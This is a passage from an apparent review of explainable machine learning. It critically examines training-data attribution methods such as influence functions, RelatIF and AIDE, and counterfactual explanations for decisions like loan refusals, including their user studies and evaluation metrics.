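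For a network with 2,600 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 on the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet-50, it was 0.22. The training procedure also mattered. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large parameters and 0.51 when it did not. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images tested.

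The ImageNet result is hard to interpret, as Basu and colleagues recognise. When they trained the original network for longer without deleting anything, the loss on one of the two images fell by 0.68. A change that big could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million.

Epifano and colleagues argue that the fragility may lie in the checking procedure. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of size on accuracy. They also give an example of two sets of estimates with the same rank correlation, about 0.85, only one of which closely followed the real changes. On the digits, they saw the loss fluctuate during the extra training, a sign that the network had left the minimum the formula relies on. But their correlations also fell sharply in larger networks, and their criticism leaves no trustworthy test that the estimates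 pass. They say they could not establish where the procedure fails.

Part of the answer may be that influence functions estimate something slightly different from the effect of retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, cite work by Bae and colleagues, which found that the scores better match what happens when an example is removed and the model is penalised for departing from its original outputs. That suits an explanation quite well, because someone asking about this model's output has little use for knowing how a retrained model would behave.

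Whether the influence estimates are accurate is a separate question from whether the examples look relevant. Basu and colleagues show that the five most influential training images for a picture of an aeroplane were all aeroplanes, but two of the five for a picture of a bird were not birds. For a kit fox, the top 25 included dingoes and red wolves but also an iguana and an African elephant. A later paper cites Epifano and colleagues for the view that influence functions are not badly broken and only sometimes return dissimilar examples, but Epifano and colleagues' argument is about how to check the estimates. The pictures can't show whether influence functions are badly broken, because a bad estimate could put an elephant on the list, but so could a perfect one if the elephant was an outlier like the 15-day delivery.

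### Discounting globally influential examples

RelatIF, the method that Barshan and colleagues propose, limits how much an example may affect the model as a whole. Suppose the parameters may move only a small distance *δ*. Changing the weight of *z* by *ε* moves them by |*ε*| times the length of *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), so the most the weight can change is *δ* divided by that length. The greatest possible effect on the case is then proportional to

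|*g*(*z*ₜ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)| / ‖*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)‖,

where the double bars mean length. Dividing by the length leaves only the alignment between the example's effect and the case. In the courier's model, which has a single parameter, all five deliveries would tie. A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses, and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

RelatIF's examples are much more specific to the case. For 10,000 test photographs and five examples each, ordinary influence returned 4,869 different training images, and RelatIF returned more than 26,000. Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test digits. Removing ordinary influence's top example raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average. Removing RelatIF's raised it by 0.0084, about a fifth less, but moved the parameters only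 about a tenth as far, so it had much less effect on the model as a whole.

Another model in the paper guesses which language a surname comes from. To explain why the model classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, including "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov". RelatIF's list is easier to accept as a reason for the classification, though the paper did not test this with users.

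The first list could be more useful to someone improving the model, because it shows where the model performs poorly on Russian names. Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist with faulty data may want to see both lists. RelatIF can also demote an example that is both unusual and relevant. If the bank had wrongly recorded a past borrower as a defaulter, and that borrower's file closely matched the applicant's, the officer checking the refusal would need to see that record. But the model would probably fit the record badly, and RelatIF would rank it lower because of its wider effect on the model.

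### How AIDE chooses examples

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) designed *AIDE* to keep such examples. It doesn't penalize examples for wide influence, and it looks for ones that resemble the case, so an outlier can appear if it is similar to the case. The method also responds to a complaint in Keane and colleagues' review of counterfactuals that researchers neglect what users want an explanation for.

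AIDE calculates the influence of every training example on the case. It then sorts the examples into four groups by the sign of their influence and by whether their label matches the model's output. The last column applies the groups to an applicant who the bank's model predicts will default.

| Group | Influence | Label | Likely member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Same | A similar borrower who defaulted |
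| Support by contrast | Positive | Different | A borrower with a much better file who repaid |
| Oppose | Negative | Different | A similar borrower who repaid |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Same | A borrower with a much better file who defaulted |

Next, AIDE discards examples with weak influence. It finds the range that contains the middle half of the scores, and keeps only examples whose scores are more than three times the width of that range above or below it. If the middle half ran from −0.01 to 0.01, AIDE would keep scores above 0.07 and below −0.07. Statisticians often use this rule to remove outliers, but AIDE uses it to find the examples worth considering.

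From what remains in each group, AIDE builds a small set that maximises

Σ (*α*|*I*| + *βP*) + *γD*.

*I* is an example's influence. *P* is its proximity, measured as the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations (embeddings) of the example and of the case. *D* is the diversity of the set, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between its members. The sum is over the examples in the set, and AIDE adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the total most.

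Nematov and colleagues set the weights for influence (*α*), proximity (*β*) and diversity (*γ*) to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose that influence, like proximity, runs from 0 to 1. An outlier with an influence of 0.9 and a proximity of 0.1 scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. An example with an influence of 0.5 and a proximity of 0.8 scores 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.74, so AIDE picks it first. For the second pick, a near-copy of that example might score 0.72 and a more distinct one 0.66. If their similarities to the first example are 0.95 and 0.6, diversity adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.025 for the near-copy and 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 for the other. AIDE then picks the more distinct example, because its total is 0.86 and the near-copy's is 0.745.

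These results depend heavily on the weights. With 0.8 on influence and 0.2 on proximity, the outlier would score 0.74 and the similar example 0.56. The paper reports using weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in all its experiments, but also describes giving influence the higher weight for images, where the similarity measure was less reliable. Nematov and colleagues chose the weights by trying different values, and a bank would have to do the same without knowing which examples its customers would find relevant.

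### Which groups the user sees

The last step depends on the user's intent, which in AIDE means whether the user regards the output as correct, wrong or ambiguous:

- For a correct output, AIDE shows support and support by contrast, to explain why the model chose this answer and not the other.
- For an ambiguous output, it shows support and oppose, so that the user can weigh the two possible answers.
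- For a wrong output, it shows all four groups, because the cause could be mislabelled examples or a misleading pattern in the data.

In one test, a model that sorted pictures into dogs and fish misclassified a fish as a dog. People appeared in all the "support" and "oppose" examples but not in the "support by contrast" examples. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model associated people with dogs, and then found other misclassified pictures of fish with people. The supporting examples alone could have raised this suspicion, but the contrast made it easier to check.

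When the model's output is wrong, a training example's influence depends on whether it is calculated with the case's true label or the predicted one. Nematov and colleagues prove that, with two classes and the usual loss, switching the case's label reverses the sign of every influence score and multiplies them all by the same factor. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80%, each example's influence calculated for that answer is −¼ of its influence calculated for the right one. The same examples have the largest influence under either label, but those that support one answer oppose the other. The paper defines influence using the true label, but its groups of supporters and opponents make sense for a wrong output only if the software uses the predicted label.

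Asking users whether the output is correct is also a problem when they don't know. Someone who mistakes a wrong output for a correct one would see only the two groups of examples that support it, and not the opposing examples that might have changed their mind. Showing both supporting and opposing examples by default would be safer for a user deciding whether to trust the model.

### Finding rules planted in the data

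To test whether AIDE finds the real reasons for an output, Nematov and colleagues planted three rules in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. For the first rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them as spam. For the second, they relabelled most short messages containing a question mark as spam. For the third, they relabelled most messages containing four digits in a row as legitimate. They left a minority of exceptions to each rule. The trained models classified 83% to 92% of the relevant test messages according to the rules.

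An ideal explanation of such an output would list training examples that follow the rule as support and examples that break it as opposition. For each rule, the table gives the share of supporting examples that followed it and the share of opposing examples that broke it. Datamodels trains many models on different subsets of the data and fits a linear model to the results. TraceIn adds up gradient products from several points during training.

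| Rule and share | AIDE | Influence functions | RelatIF | Datamodels | TraceIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French messages, followers | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| French messages, breakers | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Short questions, followers | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Short questions, breakers | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Four digits, followers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
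| Four digits, breakers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

RelatIF scored low, which confirms that its discount can remove the evidence a user needs. The rule breakers contradicted most of the messages like them, so they had high losses, and RelatIF discounted them as outliers. Ordinary influence did nearly as well as AIDE on two of the three rules. This is surprising because it has a reputation for returning irrelevant outliers, but in this test the unusual examples were the right ones to return.

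AIDE's advantage on short questions is large, but it may not come from influence. AIDE's support group contains only examples with the same label as the output, which removes rule breakers, and its proximity term favours messages that resemble the case. French messages probably have similar embeddings, so a search for the nearest messages with the same label, which the experiment did not include, might have found the followers too.

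### The study with 33 people

Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate AIDE's explanations of one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous output. Of these, 31 said the explanation helped them understand the correct output, 26 said so for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. Twenty-nine agreed that the examples were relevant to the intent in question. The paper reports that everyone thought the contrast between groups improved their understanding, but its detailed results include one neutral answer.

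The volunteers saw only AIDE. Nematov and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods because it visibly offers more information, and they feared that participants would guess which answers the researchers wanted. Participants could still guess this when shown only AIDE, and without a baseline the ratings can't show whether four groups of examples are better than a few similar ones. The volunteers also didn't have to work out whether an output was correct, because the study presented each one under the matching intent.

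### Similar to the model, similar to a person

AIDE gives most of the weight to proximity, so the usefulness of its examples depends largely on whether cases that are close in the model's embedding also look related to a person. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a user who can't see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

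Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) devised two tests of this for *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. In the identical class test, a method passes if the training example it ranks first has the same class as the model's output. Otherwise the explanation would amount to calling a picture a cat because it resembles a dog. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two, so that cats and lorries might both belong to class A, and trained a model to tell the two apart. A method passes if its top example for a cat is another cat and not a lorry. They ran both tests on six datasets of images, text and tables, with these average pass rates:

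| Measure of relevance | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine similarity of final-layer embeddings | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses the tests, gives the pass rate for random choice as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for ten equally common classes. Influence passes more often than that but still fails most of the time. Hanawa and colleagues trace its failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked highest for cases of every class. Barshan and colleagues had identified the same cause.

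Gradients had an advantage in the class test, where their score was near-perfect, because a gradient depends on the example's label as well as its input. Hanawa and colleagues show that in a simple classifier this makes examples with the same label more similar. An embedding is computed without the label. AIDE's support group would pass the class test automatically, since it includes only examples with the same label. The subclass test is therefore more informative about AIDE's proximity term. Similarity between final-layer embeddings, the measure most like that term, ranked an example from the wrong subclass first about a third of the time.

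A model that only has to separate A from B may not learn to distinguish cats from lorries. If it treats them alike, a lorry can be an accurate example of what is similar to a cat for the model and still mean nothing to the person looking at the cat. Similarly, the revealing examples for the misclassified fish were pictures of dogs with people, which helped because the user was looking for an error. Someone who only wanted reassurance about a correct output would probably have found them odd.

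Passing the tests does not guarantee relevance either. A past business borrower who defaulted on a loan fifty times larger than the applicant's would pass the class test. Hanawa and colleagues describe the tests, which involved no users, as minimal requirements for plausibility. A bank could also ask loan officers which past customers they would compare with an applicant, and check how often the model's nearest neighbours were among those customers.

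### Selecting examples for language models

When a language model's output is being explained, the case may be a whole paragraph of generated text, which has no class for training examples to match. Schoenegger and Roth propose scoring a set of examples by how closely a weighted average of their gradients reproduces the gradient of the case. They divide the squared length of the case's gradient by the squared error of this reconstruction and express the result in decibels. A score of zero means that the error is as large as it would be with no examples.

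Suppose the case's gradient is (3, 1), with a squared length of 10. An example with gradient (2, 0) differs from it by (1, 1), a squared error of 2. The ratio of squared length to squared error is 5, which gives a score of about 7 decibels. An outlier with gradient (10, 0) differs by (−7, 1), a squared error of 50, for a score of about −7 decibels. If we ignore *H*, the outlier has five times the influence of the first example, and RelatIF ranks the two equally because their gradients point in the same direction. Unlike influence and RelatIF, the new score penalizes the outlier for having a much larger gradient than the case.

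Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models and chose training examples to explain the models' answers to 1,000 prompts. Common strategies, such as taking the most influential examples, often scored worse than choosing at random. Schoenegger and Roth recommend balancing influence with how well the chosen examples represent the other highly influential ones. They also criticise methods that reward diversity, such as AIDE, because these favour outliers, which make a set more diverse.

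The score may exaggerate how much worse the selected examples are than random ones. Examples that the model has learned well have small gradients, and the average of a few of them is close to zero, which scores about zero decibels. Outliers can score far below that. To check that the score measures more than this, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected examples, and found that the score could predict whether this made the original answer more likely. They leave it to future studies to test whether readers find the selections useful.

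Other recent work tries to improve the underlying estimates. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one copy of the model towards an output and another copy away from it, then looks for training text on which the two copies' losses differ. The method works for the style of an answer as well as its facts, and its results agreed closely with those from models retrained from scratch.

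### Who wants to see training examples

Barshan and colleagues envisioned an end user who would find RelatIF's examples intuitive. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) doubted that researchers knew who their users were. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* reports their interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of tracing outputs to training data. Two who used chatbots in human resources had no interest in the training data, and a health worker who was curious about how the system worked had no time to look into it. The developers cared a great deal about the training data because faulty data caused many of their problems.

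Even they disagreed about which examples were worth seeing. Some wanted to find faulty data, a task ordinary influence is well suited to, and others wanted training examples similar to a particular case, which RelatIF and AIDE are better at finding. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) is also aimed at developers. It argues that researchers should judge these methods by how much they improve decisions about what data to train on, and that the methods' distinctive contribution is to explain why some data helped.

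Nguyen and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 31 developers, who had to find out why a model had misclassified a bird or misjudged someone's credit. A mock-up of a debugging tool let them define relevance themselves. They could choose to remove a training example, relabel it or give it ten times the weight, and see the effect on either the loss or the probability of a class. Standard influence measures how removing an example changes the loss, but the developers showed no significant preference for removal or for loss. Their choice of action depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspects a wrong label, for example, wants to know what correcting it would do, which they can't learn from the effect of deleting the example.

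The participants did clearly prefer seeing ten examples to seeing one. Influence is calculated separately for each example, but examples can overlap or reinforce one another, so ten high scores do not give the combined effect of the ten. In early experiments with a larger image classifier, Basu and colleagues found that estimates for whole groups correlated at only 0.01 to 0.18 with the real effects. Looking at more examples also took the participants almost no effort, and the mock-up allowed no more than ten. Developers fixing a real fault might want fifty, or might stop at the third if it had the wrong label.

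## Building counterfactuals that people find believable and useful

A counterfactual for a refused loan applicant is a copy of their file, changed only as much as it takes to reverse the decision. This leaves the applicant less to compare than the file of a real customer who got a loan, which the bank could show instead but which might differ from theirs in a dozen places. However, the altered file may describe a person who could not exist, or one the applicant could never become.

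### The closest case with a different output

Wachter and colleagues turned the search into a minimisation problem. Let *x* be the case, *x*′ the changed case, *f* the model's score and *y*′ the score that would bring the desired output. The software looks for the *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The squared term is a penalty for missing the target score, and *d* is the distance between the two versions of the case. *λ* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time, until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate *d*, it divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median) and adds up the results.

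Suppose a bank's model gives two points for every £1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and approves loans at 100 points. An applicant with £30,000 and four years scores 80. If the median absolute deviations are £10,000 and two years, these changes would each add the missing 20 points:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| £10,000 more income | 1 |
| £5,000 more income and two more years | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
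| Four more years | 2 |

The closest counterfactual is therefore an income of £40,000. With *λ* at 0.001, the software would change nothing, because the penalty for missing the target by 20 points is only 0.4. At 0.01, it would raise income by £8,750 and reach only 97.5 points, which is still a refusal. At 1, it would reach £39,987.50 and 99.975 points, which is close enough.

The choice of distance also affects how many features change. If *d* added up the squares of the scaled changes, the closest counterfactual would be £8,000 more income and 0.8 more years in the job, because squaring makes one large change add more to the distance than two moderate ones. Wachter and colleagues preferred the unsquared version, which tends to leave most features unchanged, so its explanations are easier to understand.

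### Further demands on the changed case

Many later methods limit the number of changes directly. They also restrict which features can change, since the formula treats all of them as adjustable. A designer might hold someone's place of birth constant and allow their level of education to rise but not fall. Even a possible change can be outside a person's control. For example, a loan applicant's age will increase, but a bank can't usefully advise the applicant to get older.

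Keeping a feature fixed can also hide something the applicant needs to know. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from data known to produce bias against Black students. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. A search that kept race fixed would have missed this evidence. A student couldn't follow such a counterfactual as advice, but could use it to contest the decision.

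In the same example, the dataset recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers solved this by allowing only 0 and 1, but values that are each valid can still form an unlikely combination. They compared the problem to photographs that a classifier mislabels after a change people can barely see, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the range of real ones.

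Newer methods therefore also require the changed case, *x*′, to belong to a set of acceptable cases, *P*. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) writes this condition as *x*′ ∈ *P*. *P* might contain every case in regions where the training data are dense, or only the training examples themselves. In the loan example, suppose the nearest approved customer in the data earned £42,000 and had five years in the job. That customer is at a distance of 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 from the applicant, compared with 1 for the unrestricted counterfactual. The condition makes the changed case more realistic but requires a larger change from the applicant.

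### A review of 100 methods

Each of these demands is a guess about what people find believable or useful. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods and examined how often researchers had checked such guesses. Of the 117 papers they counted, 36 included a user study of any kind. Only 25 of the 100 papers that proposed a method tested it on people, and only 7 compared it with another method in a user study.

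Existing studies mostly compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation. They tended to find that counterfactuals helped, but couldn't show whether one method's extra conditions made its counterfactuals better. Researchers also disagreed about basic design choices, such as how many changes a counterfactual should make. Some aimed for one or two, while others accepted between 8 and 30. One research group tested this with people, who rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one.

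Most papers estimated the plausibility of counterfactuals with computed measures instead of user studies. The most common measure was closeness to the original case. Keane and colleagues point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but makes no sense. Papers also calculated closeness in different ways.

Another stand-in was whether the changed case resembled the training data. This measure can conflict with closeness to the original case, as the review shows with two counterfactuals for an EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain. One was a real recording from the dataset, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other was synthetic and about ten times closer, at 3.88, but it had a spike that made it unlike the rest of the data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would accept either.

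Other papers relied on changing the right features, such as ones that a person can control. Keane and colleagues found no direct evidence of how this affects people's judgement, though the idea sounds reasonable. The way researchers used all these measures is also somewhat circular. If they design a method to stay within the data and then score it on whether it does, a good result confirms that the software works but doesn't show whether people believe the counterfactuals.

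### Coverage, and what the benchmarks assume

A method that usually works may still fail many of the people who need it. Keane and Smyth's coverage measure estimates how much of a dataset has good counterfactuals available. The coverage set contains every case in the dataset that would be an acceptable counterfactual for some other case, and coverage is the size of this set divided by the size of the dataset.

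Keane and Smyth counted a counterfactual as acceptable if it differed from the case in no more than two features. These five past applicants show how the measure works:

| Applicant | Income | Job | Debts | Home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Low | New | High | Rents | Refused |
| Ben | Low | Steady | Low | Rents | Refused |
| Cal | High | New | High | Owns | Refused |
| Dee | High | Steady | Low | Rents | Approved |
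| Eve | High | Steady | Low | Owns | Approved |

Ben differs from Dee only in income, and from Eve in income and home. Cal differs from Eve in job and debts. Ava differs from both approved applicants in at least three features. The coverage set is therefore Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve, and coverage is 4/5, or 80%. With a limit of one change, only Ben and Dee would qualify, and coverage would be 40%. With a limit of three, everyone would qualify, and coverage would be 100%. Coverage of the same data therefore depends on the chosen limit.

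The definition counts cases that can serve as counterfactuals, not cases that have one. This makes no difference here, because Ben and Eve are two changes apart whichever one we start from. But a bank that wanted to explain refusals would accept only approved applicants as counterfactuals. The coverage set would then be Dee and Eve, or 40% of the applicants, although two of the three refused applicants have an acceptable counterfactual.

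Keane and colleagues propose four benchmarks, which are coverage, distance, the number of changes, and relative distance. For coverage, they provisionally set a limit of three changes and separately count counterfactuals that look unlike the data. Relative distance is the average distance between cases and a method's counterfactuals, divided by the average distance between pairs of real cases with opposite outcomes. For the EEG pair alone, that would be 3.88/38.29, or about 0.10, so the recording with the spike would score very well.

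Anyone who ranks methods by these benchmarks assumes that people judge distance roughly as the formulas do, prefer few changes, and find cases unlike the data unbelievable, and that a counterfactual is better if it is closer than any real case. Keane and colleagues say that user studies still need to test these assumptions. They offer no benchmark for whether a person could make the changes, because researchers would first have to agree on which features can be changed in every dataset.

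### Computed scores and people's ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested several of these assumptions. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers asked whether "the provided explanation" was plausible, so some people may have judged the changed case and others the reasoning. The five ratings largely rose and fell together, and the researchers averaged them.

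Of seven computed scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all the counterfactuals, with a correlation of 0.31. The trust score measures how much closer the changed case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six scores, including the number of changes, their total size and the distance from the training data, had correlations weaker than 0.1.

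The overall figures combine opposite patterns. For mushrooms, the number and size of changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The paper concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. But its answer scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the numbers. If the correlations use the raw answers, people preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and a high trust score went with worse ratings.

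The relationship is weak whichever way the scale runs. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, and on average the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. A weaker one may exist, but the scores would still be a poor substitute for asking people.

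*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) reports a study of 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants supplied details of their own jobs, education and homes, and each received a refusal and five sets of suggested changes. Their willingness to accept the suggestions was unrelated to the number or size of the changes. They were most willing to act on the suggestions closest to their current circumstances, but their willingness to act did not otherwise vary with distance.

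This is evidence against using distance to rank any but the very closest counterfactuals, although the suggestions were odd. A hidden rule about income caused the loan refusals, but the researchers left income out of the advice. The software found someone who earned a third more than the participant and suggested becoming like that person in other ways, such as studying abroad or using LinkedIn. People who doubted that these changes would get them a loan had little reason to care how many were on the list.

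### Distance according to the applicant

Distance performs badly partly because the same change is harder for some people than for others. For the applicant with 80 points, earning £10,000 more has a distance of 1, and staying four more years in the job has a distance of 2. If this applicant finds a scaled unit of income three times as hard to gain as one of employment, the distances become 3 and 2, and staying in the job is the closer option.

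Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, first set such weights themselves, based on their own ideas about what people find difficult. They gave 20 people pairs of counterfactuals for refused loans, with one closer by plain distance and the other closer by the researchers' weights. People chose the one closer by plain distance about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted people's choices less well than treating all features alike.

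The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices between counterfactuals, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. In the second, each person chose between the counterfactual closest by those weights and one that was closer by plain distance. People chose according to their own weights 80% of the time.

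The interviewers also gradually increased some changes until people rejected them. One participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, because that would mean finding another job. A weighted distance alone would miss such limits, since it could still favour a counterfactual with an impossible change if the other changes were small enough. The researchers therefore proposed discarding any counterfactual that exceeds a person's limits, then choosing the closest of the rest by that person's weights. This procedure predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers had developed it from the same interviews.

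Round numbers made no difference to people's choices; they were as willing to choose an income of $5,257.29 a month as one of $5,500. A house with 2.312 rooms is probably a problem because rooms come in whole numbers, not because the figure isn't round.

All of these refusals were imaginary, and people may not be willing to act on the option they prefer. In the first study, some people picked a counterfactual only because the other was unacceptable. A bank is also unlikely to interview every applicant for an hour. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, found that the statistical model behind these personal weights outperformed the alternatives only when a language model supplied additional comparisons in place of people. That would save time, but a language model's estimates of difficulty could be wrong for an individual applicant,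 just as the researchers' own weights were.

Other ratings also suggest that people value changes they can make. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether the changes were realistic and the person could make them) and trust that the changes would have the promised effect. With the other ratings equal, an extra point for either on a six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction. Ratings of complexity were mostly independent of the rest, so more detail did not necessarily lower satisfaction.

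Together, the seven ratings explained about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction, far more than Liedeker and colleagues' computed scores did. This is partly because the same person supplied all the ratings, and someone who liked a counterfactual may have rated it higher on everything. The ratings also don't provide a way for software to calculate feasibility. One counterfactual advised a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education to get a bachelor's degree if she wanted an above-average salary. This advice changes only one thing, the fewest possible, so a count of changes would not show how hard it is to follow.

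### Learning from counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo

How much people like an explanation also doesn't always match how much they learn from it. Kuhl and colleagues measured learning with an online game, the Alien Zoo, in which players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on its diet. Players don't know that growth rises with the number of leaves from plant 2, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5. After every second round, the game shows the player's last two diets and, for each, a diet that would have worked better.

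Kuhl and colleagues randomly divided 100 people into two groups. One group saw the closest better diet, and the other saw what the paper calls computationally plausible counterfactuals, which came only from the model's training data. They expected the training-data group to learn more because its examples would give a more accurate picture of the data. They excluded 26 people for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

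Everyone started with 10 aliens and played 12 rounds. Both groups improved, but the closest group ended with larger packs, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The average difference over the whole game was not significant. The paper seems to print the test statistics for rounds 11 and 12 in the wrong order. The round 11 result (p = 0.012) would not be significant after correcting for comparisons across 12 rounds, so the finding depends mainly on round 12.

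The closest group performed better but did not know the rule any better. When asked which plants mattered, both groups were right about roughly three of the five. They also gave their explanations similar ratings for usefulness, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in performance.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a newcomer does not know which alien diets are normal, so a typical diet is no more believable than any other. The newcomer can, however, recognise a diet similar to the one they just tried. Larger differences may also have been harder to take in. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

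The researchers removed training data so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ, leaving at most a third of the possible diets. With fuller data, the nearest training example would often have been almost as close as the unrestricted counterfactual. Players could also change any part of a diet independently of the rest. Loan applicants have some idea of what a normal file looks like and can't change every entry, so realism may matter more to them than it did to the game's players.

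### A range instead of a single point

The closest counterfactual is usually at the point where the model's output changes. If the counterfactual income is £40,000, an applicant who reaches only £39,500 will be refused again. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as an income of £41,000 to £45,000 and four to five years in the job, and any combination within the ranges would produce the desired output.

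Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges help people more than single points. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a model, and randomly assigned them to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature attributions or no explanation. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's prediction by 50,000. There were three tasks:

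| Task | What people did | Intervals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses, with the model's prediction and any explanation | Estimated the true price | Smaller errors |
| 20 houses, with neither | Estimated the true price and the model's prediction | No significant difference |
| 30 houses, with neither | Chose whether to rely on the model or themselves | Chose the model more often, but only when they had all the facts about the house |

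Point counterfactuals and attributions did not significantly improve on no explanation in any task. The paper treats estimates in the first task as a measure of understanding, and reliance on the model in the third as demonstrated trust. Only intervals did better than the control group on those measures.

The paper also claims that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but its results do not support this. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, and the advantage of point counterfactuals over the control group in the first task was fairly close to significant (*p* = 0.079). Two results can fall on either side of the significance threshold without being reliably different from each other. The abstract describes a within-subjects design, in which everyone would have seen every type of explanation, but each person saw only one.

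The first task is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because the model's prediction was on the screen and people could have made smaller errors by staying closer to it. Predicting the model's output for a new house is a more direct test, and intervals made no significant difference there. The intervals may have made people more willing to use the model without teaching them how it worked. The study also can't show whether a range is more useful than a single value to an applicant who has to act on it, because nobody in the study wanted to change a house.

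### Circumstances the model does not know about

A counterfactual can be close, realistic and within a person's power and still be poor advice. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, give the example of a parent who can't take on more shifts because of childcare. A single counterfactual that advises earning $10,000 more doesn't help this parent, and it leaves out the option of reducing their credit use by paying for some things with a debit card, which they might easily have done.

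Three experiments tested this problem by having people act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had refused. Participants read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. They could see when each course would run, information the algorithm didn't have. In some versions the timetable suited the courses that the explanation pointed to, and in others taking those courses meant a long wait.

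The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the features that counted most, as the notices from US lenders do. The researchers expected counterfactuals to produce more successful applications, but the two did about equally well. When the timetable was awkward, people with counterfactuals made plans that took longer. Most of them said they had concentrated on getting the student accepted, whereas people with reason codes more often considered speed as well.

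Adding the size of each feature's contribution to the reason codes brought no significant improvement. Offering two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, which supports Wachter and colleagues' view that several counterfactuals are often better than one. But when the timetable was awkward, the plans still took longer than with reason codes. People liked reason codes least in all three experiments, so a bank that chose explanations by customer preference would have rejected the format that got students accepted sooner when the timetable was awkward.

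## Scoring explanations by how well they match human ones
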